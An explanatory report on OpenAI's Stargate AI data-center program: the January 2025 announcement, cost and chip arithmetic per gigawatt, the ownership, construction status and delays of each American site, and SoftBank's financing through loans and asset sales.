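# The Stargate joint venture and the concentration of frontier AI computing power

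## What was announced at the White House in January 2025?

Stargate is a plan to build AI data centers in the United States for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it at the White House on January 21, 2025, with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American software and cloud company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX. The partners said the investment would total $500 billion over four years.

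OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest" $500 billion and will begin deploying $100 billion of it "immediately". The initial equity funders, which would invest in return for part of the company, were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI took operational responsibility, with SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, as chairman. The announcement separately listed the technology partners as Microsoft, Oracle, OpenAI, the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips. OpenAI was therefore a part-owner, the operator and a customer. The announcement did not give the ownership shares, the split between equity and borrowing, or any site outside Texas.

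Four men spoke about the project at the event: President Trump, Son, Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman. Nobody from MGX, Nvidia or Microsoft did. According to the transcript of Trump's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025), Trump promised "at least" $500 billion. Son was more careful, saying that the partners had signed the day before and would start deploying $100 billion, with "a goal" of reaching $500 billion within Trump's term. Son also recalled that he had promised Trump $100 billion a month earlier, that Trump had asked for $200 billion, and that he was now coming back with $500 billion. A few minutes later, Trump counted the earlier money as separate and additional, though Son's account sounds like one pledge that grew. Elon Musk soon cast doubt on the total, according to CBS News'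 *Trump announces up to $500 billion in private sector AI infrastructure investment* (2025).

Ellison said that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were already under construction at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and that the number would rise to twenty. Trump offered emergency declarations to help the partners generate their own electricity.

The January announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, though people now associate the pledge with 10 gigawatts. In a joint release that September, SoftBank (2025) and its partners referred to January's "$500 billion, 10-gigawatt commitment". The same release described Stargate as OpenAI's "overarching AI infrastructure platform", whereas in January it was a company. The name has since had two meanings: the Stargate joint venture, which is the company announced in January 2025, and the Stargate label, which OpenAI applies to data center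 projects regardless of who owns them.

### Why a frontier developer needs so much compute

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run AI models. People in the industry measure it in chips, arithmetical operations or electrical power. A frontier developer, meaning a company whose best models are at or near the highest capability available at the time, uses compute for training and inference. Training produces a model by having thousands of chips process a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers until its predictions improve. Inference runs the model, either for users or for the developer's own research. A training run ends, but demand for inference keeps rising as long as more people use the model or use it for longer tasks.

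The chips are mostly graphics processors, or GPUs, which carry out huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. They have to exchange data quickly, so builders pack them close together in racks. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall, and they draw over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the growth of AI. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on about 25,000 older GPUs. In the same explainer, Epoch AI estimates that the Abilene site will have more than 250 times that cluster's computing power.

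Growth in training compute is behind this. Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train frontier models increases about fivefold a year. Its example is Grok 4, a 2025 model from Musk's company xAI, which took about 100,000 H100-equivalents to train (one H100-equivalent is the performance of one Nvidia H100, a common chip of 2023 and 2024). Extrapolating, two more years of fivefold growth would multiply that by 25, to 2.5 million, though Epoch AI notes that longer training runs could use fewer chips.

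The leading AI supercomputers have grown more slowly than the largest training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year. Some of the growth in training must therefore have come from elsewhere, such as longer runs. The hardware cost of the leading systems doubled every year, according to the same study. Recent growth at the very top has been faster, with the record for computing capacity at a single site doubling every seven months since August 2024 in the listings on Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

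In October 2024, before Stargate was announced, Altman complained that a lack of processing power had delayed OpenAI's products, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*.

### What one gigawatt buys

Companies usually describe large data centers by the electrical power they can draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). A company's figure can refer to the computing equipment alone (IT power) or to the whole site, including the cooling, and the whole site typically needs about 1.3 times as much. IT power also covers the other parts of the servers, the networking and similar overheads, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* multiplies the AI chips' own consumption by 1.74 to account for them. About 44% of a site's capacity (1 ÷ 1.3 ÷ 1.74) therefore reaches the AI chips.

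To turn a gigawatt into chips and dollars, one can follow the arithmetic of Bernstein, an investment research firm, for Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. The June 2026 estimate appears in Chinese in an article by 卜, *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?*. Each rack holds 72 chips, draws 220 kilowatts and costs about $9.1 million. Racks take about 78% of the site's power, which fits Epoch AI's factor of 1.3. For one gigawatt of whole-site capacity:

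- 1,000,000 kW × 0.78 ÷ 220 kW ≈ 3,550 racks (Bernstein has 3,557, presumably from an unrounded percentage)
- 3,557 racks × 72 chips ≈ 256,000 chips
- 3,557 racks × $9.1 million ≈ $32 billion, plus about $15 billion for land, buildings, and electrical and mechanical equipment ≈ $47 billion

In October 2026 Bernstein cut its rack price to $7.52 million, mostly because it changed its assumptions about memory and storage. It now put the cost of a gigawatt at $34.6 billion to $39.5 billion depending on the chip, with Vera Rubin the most expensive. The Chinese financial site 金融界 reported these figures in *伯恩斯坦：1GW数据中心资本开支约346亿至395亿美元* (2026). The lower rack price alone would only reduce the June total to about $42 billion, so the analysts must have lowered something else too.

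Using a different method, Epoch AI estimates a somewhat lower cost of about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-site capacity. This is equivalent to $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to construction. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to every generation of chip, so its estimate does not track the price of any one product. A fair working range is $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt of whole-site capacity.

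The number of chips per gigawatt depends heavily on the chip generation. In July 2025, OpenAI expected over 5 gigawatts to run over 2 million chips, or roughly 400,000 per gigawatt (*Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle*). The Vera Rubin figure is lower because each chip needs more power, but it doesn't mean less compute. A Vera Rubin rack has 3.5 times the performance of its predecessor, according to Bernstein. Chip counts from different years are therefore a poor way to compare sites.

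OpenAI's figures of $500 billion for 10 gigawatts work out to $50 billion per gigawatt, which is higher than all these estimates. At $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt, $500 billion would pay for roughly 13 to 17 gigawatts, and the "immediate" $100 billion would pay for about 2.5 to 3.3.

In a separate model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt of IT power costs about $8.5 billion a year, assuming that a large American cloud company owns the site. Most of this is the cost of the equipment spread over its useful life, so a developer with a lead in compute must keep paying to replace equipment to hold that lead. If the chips and servers last only three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion. Bernstein estimates that electricity costs much less, around $1.3 billion a year even at a high price, compared with $7.9 billion for depreciation.

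### From Microsoft's supercomputer to Oracle's buildings

The name Stargate is older than the venture. In March 2024 The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI were planning a data center project that could cost as much as $100 billion, with a supercomputer called Stargate due in 2028, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, OpenAI plan $100 billion data-center project, media report says* (2024). Stargate was to be the fifth and largest phase in a series of supercomputers built over six years, and Microsoft would probably finance it, according to DBTA's *Microsoft and OpenAI Reportedly Working on $100 Billion Data Center Project*. Freethink's *OpenAI and Microsoft are reportedly planning a $100B supercomputer* notes that The Information relied on three anonymous sources, one of whom had seen Microsoft's cost estimates, and described a machine with millions of specialized chips. When the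 venture was announced in January 2025, $100 billion was only the first installment, and Microsoft was no longer the expected financier.

Microsoft had been OpenAI's main source of compute until then. It invested $1 billion in 2019 and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Microsoft rented OpenAI computing power from its own data centers through its Azure service. Exclusivity meant OpenAI could expand only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build for it, and a venture with Oracle and SoftBank needed Microsoft's consent.

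On the day of the White House event, Microsoft (2025) announced that it would replace its exclusivity on OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal. Thurrott's *Microsoft Announces Changes to OpenAI’s Azure Exclusivity on New Cloud Capacity* explains that Microsoft gets the first chance to supply any new capacity OpenAI wants, and OpenAI may go elsewhere if Microsoft declines. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". The programming interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models stayed exclusive to Azure, and OpenAI made a large new commitment to buy Azure services.

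Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal after nine months, on October 28, 2025, in a wider agreement about OpenAI's corporate structure (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI contracted to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, and Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the deal. On April 27, 2026, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could serve all its products on any cloud, although Azure remains the primary one and normally gets new products first. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had cloud deals with Amazon and Google by then.

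OpenAI twice promised to buy more from Microsoft in exchange for more freedom to use other suppliers, so its compute outside Azure came on top of a growing Azure commitment. The October 2025 terms also allow Microsoft to pursue artificial general intelligence (loosely, AI that matches people at most intellectual work) alone or with other partners, which leaves OpenAI's largest supplier free to compete with it.

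### Two hypotheses about the effect on rivals

One hypothesis is that Stargate, by committing so much compute to one developer, reduces the number of others that can compete at the frontier. Chips, grid connections and lenders' money are limited at any given time, so a customer that reserves several gigawatts may leave others waiting or paying more. A developer that cannot raise $30 billion or more for each gigawatt may then fall behind and stop competing.

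The other hypothesis is that the Stargate announcement made competitors fear being left behind and enlarge their own plans, so that the main result is more building by everyone. Press coverage adopted this view early. In July 2025, R&D World described rivals as racing to match or exceed OpenAI's ambitions. It cited Meta's plan to spend $60 billion to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year and to build a site in Louisiana that would eventually reach 5 gigawatts.

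If Stargate were narrowing the field of frontier AI developers, OpenAI's share of operating compute would rise and fewer companies would release frontier models. Those changes would also need to be linked to Stargate, for instance by a rival that lost chips, a site or a loan because Stargate's contracts had taken them. Developers also drop out because their models are poor or their customers leave. Announced gigawatts should be given little weight as evidence, because only working chips train models. As of November 2026, the largest AI data center in Epoch AI's listings was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX and not to any of Stargate's partners.

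Dates matter most in judging whether rivals expanded to match Stargate. The best evidence would be plans that rivals enlarged soon after January 2025, with Stargate given as the reason by executives or in internal documents, and with the biggest increases at OpenAI's closest competitors. Sites already under way by then are evidence against matching. In November 2025, for example, Epoch AI expected Amazon's site for the developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, to pass one gigawatt in January 2026. Even the fastest site in Epoch AI's data needed a year from the start of construction to reach that size, so work at New Carlisle must have begun by about the time Trump spoke. A general building boom could also have happened with or without Stargate, because every frontier developer faced the same growth in training and inference.

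The hypotheses can both be true. If a few very rich companies add as many gigawatts of computing capacity as OpenAI, OpenAI's share of compute need not rise, but the cost of staying at the frontier goes up for every developer without comparable backing. The number of frontier developers could then fall while the race among those remaining speeds up.

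## Who owns, builds and uses the American sites, and how much is running?

Private developers and a SoftBank subsidiary own the buildings at the American sites that carry the Stargate name, or will once they finish them, and OpenAI is a tenant or a cloud customer. The joint venture that the partners presented at the White House owns none of these data centers. By the fall of 2026, only the site at Abilene, Texas, was running.

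### A joint venture without data centers

The day after the White House event, Altman told colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion and that OpenAI would hold about 40% of the venture, according to Mascarenhas and Efrati in *OpenAI, SoftBank Each Commit $19 Billion to Stargate Data Center Venture*. His remarks implied that SoftBank would hold the same share, which would leave about a fifth for Oracle, MGX and any later investors. The legal entity, a Delaware company, is usually called Stargate LLC.

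The partners probably never carried out this plan. In June 2025 Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told investors that Stargate was "not yet formed". That summer the partners still had no binding agreement on the roles of Oracle and MGX, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder. Where's Your Ed At, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, concluded from Catz's remark that the entity was never formed, though a company can exist on paper while its owners are still negotiating. The venture seems to have made little progress after that. In February 2026 The Information, citing three people involved, reported that it had hired no staff and was not developing any data centers. The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* summarizes that report, on which all three companies declined to comment. Two months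 later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the joint venture, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI now called Stargate an "umbrella for our compute strategy".

OpenAI had first tried to build the data centers itself. After the announcement, its employees toured the country looking for sites of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts each, and executives discussed making Stargate a separate company to build them, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers*. Lenders would not back projects of that size for a company with heavy losses and an unproven business model. OpenAI then went back to Oracle and SoftBank and made a separate deal with each.

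The Stargate name spread to projects that did not include all the partners. SoftBank holds the trademark, but OpenAI used the name for data centers in Abilene and Denton, Texas, that did not involve SoftBank, as Wccftech's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim* reported in mid-2025. That September, SoftBank and its partners also counted projects with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, toward Stargate's total. Executives left Microsoft out of the total, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI ramps up 500bn Stargate AI buildout despite investor concerns* (2025), though OpenAI was still buying large amounts of compute from it.

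### Abilene, from the land to the user

The Abilene buildings stand on a campus of Lancium, a Texas company that prepares land and power connections for large electricity users. The developer is Crusoe, which builds data centers for AI. *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified* (Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues, 2025), an analysis published two days after the White House event, named Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle.

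Crusoe funds the construction through a separate joint venture with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. A Crusoe representative told Where's Your Ed At that SoftBank "is not and has not been involved in the funding". According to Wikipedia, JPMorgan Chase agreed in May 2025 to lend $2.3 billion, and Oracle leases the site. Oracle also owns the chips and runs them as part of its cloud. OpenAI rents the computing power from Oracle, so it depends on both its own contract with Oracle and Oracle's lease with the developers.

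The campus that Oracle runs for OpenAI has eight buildings, far fewer than Ellison's twenty. Each has 103 megawatts of IT power and, by Crusoe's account, 50,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for a total of 824 megawatts and about 400,000 chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts their combined performance at just over a million H100-equivalents and the capital cost at $31.2 billion. The whole site can draw about 1.2 gigawatts, nearly 1.5 times its IT power. This is higher than the usual 1.3 because cooling takes extra electricity in hot Texas summers, especially with closed-loop systems that recirculate water instead of evaporating it.

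Clearing of the land for the first two buildings began around the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the White House event. The buildings then came into use as follows, according to the same record:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| December 24, 2025 | 1–2 | 206 MW | A Texas building filing, consistent with images |
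| May 23, 2026 | 1–4 | 412 MW | Estimate from images and a statement by Oracle |
| September 10, 2026 | 1–6 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| November 1, 2026 | 1–8 | 824 MW | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

Epoch AI builds such records from commercial satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and uses models to estimate power and compute. At Abilene, its analysts counted the chillers beside each building and the cars in the parking lots. These signs are a fairly good guide to when a building is complete, but not to when its chips are working.

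Buildings 3 and 4 show how hard it is to tell how much is running. In mid-April 2026 Epoch AI counted them as operational and put the site at 0.6 gigawatts. A few days later Oracle said 200 megawatts were running, the capacity of only two buildings, and Epoch AI now dates the start of the next pair to late May. That may be too early, since *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy and data center projects, cited a Crusoe press release and listed both buildings as still offline in June.

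The November figure of 824 megawatts is a similar estimate. In March 2026, Building 8 looked roughly the way Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed it would take the same seven months to come into use. But the record's later date for Building 3 implies about eight months, which would move Building 8 to around November 18. All eight buildings have therefore probably started by now, but Oracle's last figure, from September 10, is 618 megawatts, or about 0.9 gigawatts for the whole site. Oracle said it had "delivered" this capacity to the customer, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips were installed and ready.

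The site draws electricity from the Texas grid and from its own gas turbines. An existing 200-megawatt substation was enough for the first two buildings. According to Cleanview, Crusoe spent the 13 months to January 2026 installing turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts. A one-gigawatt substation looked complete in a satellite image from July 2026.

OpenAI wrote in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) that it had already trained GPT-5.5, then its latest frontier model, at Abilene. Since only two buildings seem to have been running at that point, the training probably used no more than about 100,000 chips.

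OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but decided in early 2026 to put the additional capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then made an agreement with Crusoe for the adjacent 900 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

### Oracle's 4.5 gigawatts

In July 2025 OpenAI and Oracle announced an agreement for another 4.5 gigawatts of capacity at several American locations. Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank* reported that OpenAI signed this agreement, and a smaller one with CoreWeave, without SoftBank. OpenAI is to pay Oracle more than $30 billion a year. According to The Decoder, the two companies also share the extra cost if a project runs late or over budget, as well as any savings.

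In September 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced five new sites at an event in Abilene. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) listed them as Shackelford County and Milam County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Lordstown in Ohio, and an undisclosed location in the Midwest. The Midwestern site turned out to be Port Washington, Wisconsin, and OpenAI soon added Saline Township, Michigan. Oracle is to own the chips at the Shackelford, Doña Ana, Port Washington and Saline sites, and SoftBank is behind Milam and Lordstown. In the week of the Abilene event, OpenAI delayed a product launch outside the United States for lack of compute, Cyprus Mail reported, citing people close to Stargate.

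Shackelford is about 20 kilometers from the Abilene site. Vantage Data Centers, which belongs to the investment firms DigitalBridge and Silver Lake among others, is constructing ten single-story buildings there under the name Frontier. They will have 1.4 gigawatts of IT power, or about 2 gigawatts for the whole site, and will run entirely off the grid, according to Cleanview. Vantage has promised to hand over the first building in late 2026. But its filing with the Texas licensing department lists completion as February 15, 2027, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing the equipment. On that schedule, the first 140 megawatts would start in August 2027 and the last in November 2028. Newer chips would give the site about 3.6 times Abilene's compute with 1.7 times the IT power.

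The New Mexico site, Project Jupiter, is larger still. STACK Infrastructure, another data center developer, is constructing four buildings with a whole-site capacity of about 2.2 gigawatts. Foundation work was under way in early 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated in September 2026, projects 5.1 million H100-equivalents there by the last quarter of 2028, five times as many as at Abilene. The campus is to generate its own electricity from natural gas.

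Vantage is also developing a 1.3-gigawatt site in Port Washington, north of Milwaukee. Related Digital is developing a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Saline Township, near Detroit. Both sites will depend on the local grid. Construction had reached only the foundations at each when Epoch AI reviewed the satellite images in April 2026. It projected that both would be completed in the last quarter of 2028, as it did for Shackelford and Doña Ana.

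Oracle's four new sites have a combined whole-site capacity of 6.9 gigawatts, well above the 4.5 in the agreement. Much of the gap may be because the agreement counts only IT power. If IT power makes up the same share of capacity across the four sites as it does at Shackelford, they have about 4.8 gigawatts of it, close to the agreed figure.

### SoftBank's sites

SoftBank participates in the program through SB Energy, a subsidiary that had developed solar farms and batteries and moved into data centers in 2025. SB Energy broke ground in Milam County, northeast of Austin, that October. The partners had argued over who would own and control the site. They agreed that SB Energy would own and develop the campus, while OpenAI would sign a long lease and control the design. In January 2026 OpenAI announced the lease, for 1.2 gigawatts, and a "non-exclusive preferred partnership" with SB Energy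 and SoftBank. As part of the deal, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which gave OpenAI a stake in the company that owns the site.

*Digital Infrastructure*, on the website of the developer, SB Energy, lists Milam's capacity as only about 750 megawatts. The project may have shrunk, or the lower figure may be IT power, in which case the whole site would need roughly 1 to 1.1 gigawatts. It is also unclear who will own the chips. Epoch AI's site list has SoftBank as the owner, but that entry is based on announcements from 2025, before OpenAI signed the lease.

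Lordstown has progressed least. SoftBank and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn run a joint venture there that makes servers and data center equipment, and the data center would add at most 0.3 gigawatts. In mid-2025 OpenAI and SoftBank cut back their joint plans for the year to a single small data center in Ohio. In April 2026 Epoch AI saw some cleared land in Lordstown but no large-scale data center construction.

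Another Ohio project is now the largest. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for the PORTS-Pike campus, which SB Energy will own and operate next to a former uranium processing plant in Pike County. The first 800 megawatts of computing capacity are due in 2028 and construction should last until 2032, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The announced capacity is 10 gigawatts. However, SiliconANGLE reported that SB Energy's prospectus for its planned stock market listing describes guarantees from Nvidia for 4.25 gigawatts and a possible extension of 3.78, so the lease may cover about 8 gigawatts. Cooling and other overheads could account for the difference.

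SB Energy told investors in the same prospectus that "No data center capacity is currently in operation." Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026) quotes this line and notes that SB Energy had not started construction at PORTS-Pike. The company was working on two data centers at the time, Milam and the Cosmos Technology Campus in Travis County, Texas. The prospectus names SoftBank as the customer at Cosmos, according to an extract published by Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows stock market listings. Press reports have described Cosmos as another data center for OpenAI, but given the prospectus, it should not count toward OpenAI's compute. SB Energy expects its first data center revenue to come from a phase of about 50 megawatts at Cosmos, according to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy is constructing a data center* (2026).

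### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

The table gives whole-site capacity unless it states otherwise. The announced figures for Oracle's sites and Lordstown are Epoch AI's projections from April 2026, which convert the developers' inconsistent figures to a common basis. For unfinished sites, the table names the expected operator. OpenAI is the user at every site, but at Abilene and Oracle's other sites it has a contract with Oracle, not with the owner of the buildings.

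| Site | Owner or developer of the buildings | Operator | User | Announced | Contracted | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, Blue Owl, Primary Digital Infrastructure | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.2 GW (Apr 2026) | All eight buildings (by Sep 2026) | 0.9 GW delivered (Sep 2026); 1.2 GW estimated (Nov 2026) |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | OpenAI | 2.0 GW (Apr 2026) | Oracle agreement, 4.5 GW across several sites (Jul 2025) | 0 (Jul 2026) |
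| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | OpenAI | 2.2 GW (Apr 2026) | Same Oracle agreement | 0 (Sep 2026) |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.3 GW (Apr 2026) | Same Oracle agreement | 0 (Apr 2026) |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | OpenAI | 1.4 GW (Apr 2026) | Same Oracle agreement | 0 (Apr 2026) |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI | 1.2 GW (Jan 2026); about 750 MW on the developer's website (2026) | 1.2 GW lease (Jan 2026) | 0 (Sep 2026) |
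| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | OpenAI | Under 0.3 GW (Apr 2026) | No lease announced (Apr 2026) | 0 (Apr 2026) |
| PORTS-Pike, Ohio | SB Energy | SB Energy | OpenAI | 10 GW (Aug 2026) | 20-year lease (Aug 2026), probably for about 8 GW | 0 (Sep 2026) |

OpenAI also has contracts with cloud companies, including CoreWeave and Amazon, that use their own data centers. These contracts add to OpenAI's compute but don't appear in the table because they aren't tied to a Stargate site.

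### What has slowed construction

Disagreements delayed SoftBank's sites for much of 2025. OpenAI and SoftBank argued about where to build, particularly whether to use land controlled by SB Energy. All three main partners disputed who would ultimately control the data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners*. SoftBank gave investors a milder explanation, that choosing sites and coordinating the parties had taken longer than it had hoped, according to a summary on Alpha Spread's *SoftBank Group Corp*. These disputes can't explain much about Abilene, where SoftBank had no role and work had begun in 2024.

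The delay at Abilene is shorter, and its cause is less clear. Crusoe's building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, one year after work on them began. The buildings came into use at least two months after that date. According to Cleanview's analysis of satellite images, Amazon's Indiana site for Anthropic, begun at about the same time as Abilene, passed one gigawatt in March 2026. Abilene had about a fifth as much at the time.

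Electricity is the most serious constraint on the unfinished sites. New data centers can wait years for a large grid connection, so the developers of at least three Stargate sites are using their own gas-fired generation. This avoids the wait but makes the sites dependent on scarce generating equipment and a reliable gas supply. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis warned that problems supplying gas to Project Jupiter's fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it, could delay the campus by one or two years (relayed in Avdeev, 2026, *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные*). Epoch AI's projection in September was still for the end of 2028. The forecasts conflict, and no building is operating yet to check them against.

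The Ohio campus has the same problem on a larger scale. It needs a 9.2-gigawatt gas plant, which SB Energy does not expect to own or operate. According to Latitude Media, another SoftBank affiliate is developing the plant but had not financed it, contracted for it or started building it when SB Energy filed its prospectus. The regional grid is unlikely to have enough spare capacity to replace the plant. SB Energy also listed long waits for power equipment as a business risk.

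The campus also needs permits, and SB Energy's *FAST 41 Initiation Notice Portsmouth Data Center* requests federal help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit covering about 2,700 acres of private land. In October 2026 SB Energy was considering postponing its stock market listing to December or 2027, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. The listing was supposed to raise about $5 billion, so a postponement could delay funding for construction.

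Residents have opposed several projects. Lordstown banned future data centers, and the Michigan site met local resistance. Project Jupiter drew protests and lawsuits. In September 2026 Oracle promised New Mexico 2 gigawatts of renewable energy to ease the tension, though the campus itself will still run on gas (Darth Sahara, *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико*, 2026). The documented effects of the opposition so far are political and legal. Nobody has published an estimate of how many months it has delayed any of these sites. Three of the four sites with the clearest schedules, Shackelford, Port Washington and Saline, were still on track for 2028 when Epoch AI last reviewed them.

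### How this compares with 10 gigawatts and $500 billion

OpenAI reported in April 2026 that it had already signed contracts for more than 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States, passing its goal for 2029. It had added over 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days. OpenAI met the goal partly by counting capacity from outside the original partnership, such as 2 gigawatts from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*. It had missed an earlier, stricter target of 10 gigawatts of commitments through SoftBank and Oracle alone by the end of 2025, as The Decoder relayed from The Information.

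The operating total is much smaller. Abilene's estimated 1.2 gigawatts are 12% of the 10 gigawatts, and the capacity Oracle has confirmed is 9%. Abilene's $31.2 billion cost is about 6% of the $500 billion and less than a third of the $100 billion the partners planned to deploy "immediately". Total spending on Stargate sites must be higher, since developers have also paid for land, foundations and equipment elsewhere, but little of that spending has yet produced computing power for OpenAI.

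The original schedule could still be met if every site finishes on its projected date. Abilene, Shackelford, Doña Ana, Milam, Port Washington and Saline would then have 9.3 gigawatts by the end of 2028, and PORTS-Pike's first phase would bring the total to about 10. Son's deadline for the $500 billion was the end of Trump's term in January 2029. The schedule has almost no slack, because five of the six sites are projected to finish in the last quarter of 2028. A one-year delay at Project Jupiter alone would leave the total near 8 gigawatts.

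Spending may fall short of $500 billion even if the planned capacity is built. In Epoch AI's records, Abilene and Shackelford together cost $84 billion for 3.2 gigawatts, or about $26 billion per gigawatt of whole-site capacity. This is slightly below the usual range because so much of a Texas site's power goes to cooling. At that rate, the six sites would cost about $245 billion, roughly half the pledge. Publicly quoted investment totals can be far higher. Project Jupiter's is $165 billion, according to Darth Sahara, compared with less than $60 billion at Epoch AI's rate. The higher total presumably includes costs beyond the first set of buildings and chips, such as power plants or later replacements.

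The Ohio lease adds roughly 8 gigawatts to the 10 that OpenAI had secured by April, bringing its total under contract to about 18 gigawatts, some fifteen times the capacity of Abilene. Most of the Ohio campus will come after 2028.

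## Who pays for Stargate, and who loses if demand falls short?

Hours after the White House event, Elon Musk wrote on X that the Stargate partners "don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that Musk was wrong. Musk was not neutral, since he owned a competitor and was suing OpenAI, but the partners' own plans gave his claim some support.

OpenAI and SoftBank were each to commit $19 billion for about 40% of the joint venture, which implies total equity of about $47.5 billion ($19 billion ÷ 0.4). That is less than half of the $100 billion they promised to deploy "immediately" and less than a tenth of the $500 billion total. The remaining $450 billion or so would have to come from borrowing or future profits.

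By the same arithmetic, Oracle, MGX and any later investors would contribute about $9.5 billion. MGX's contribution is the hardest to trace. It has disclosed no payment into the joint venture, which probably never collected its equity. MGX did buy shares in OpenAI itself, in the October 2024 funding round and in an employee share sale a year later.

SoftBank later raised far more than Musk's figure. It has invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI for about 13% of the company, according to Singh's *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* OpenAI also raised a record $122 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $852 billion. Musk was right that the partners did not have $500 billion in January 2025, but they have since raised very large sums. Most of this money bought shares in OpenAI, which can spend it on salaries or Microsoft's cloud as freely as on Stargate.

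Lenders and suppliers are paying for most of the sites themselves, and they are counting on OpenAI's future revenue to repay them.

### SoftBank's loans and asset sales

SoftBank raised part of its money by selling other holdings. It told investors in November 2025 that it had sold its entire stake in Nvidia for $5.8 billion. It had also sold about $9 billion of shares in the phone company T-Mobile. Together, these sales would cover less than a quarter of the $64.6 billion.

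Much of the rest came from borrowing. SoftBank's parent company had about $104 billion of interest-bearing debt at the end of 2025. In March 2026, partly to invest more in OpenAI, it took out a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan it expects to replace with longer-term funding. Both figures come from a June article by 赵, *单日大跌超10%，软银重押OpenAI的代价开始显现？*, which draws on CNBC's reporting. In September around 20 banks lent SoftBank another $11.87 billion for two years, according to Business Standard's *Softbank Group gets upsized $11.9 billion loan in OpenAI funding push* (2026). SoftBank had sought only $10 billion, so banks were still keen to lend. Days later its shares fell by as much as 13% in a single session, according to Stanciuc's *SoftBank slides as it borrows $11.87bn more for OpenAI* (2026).

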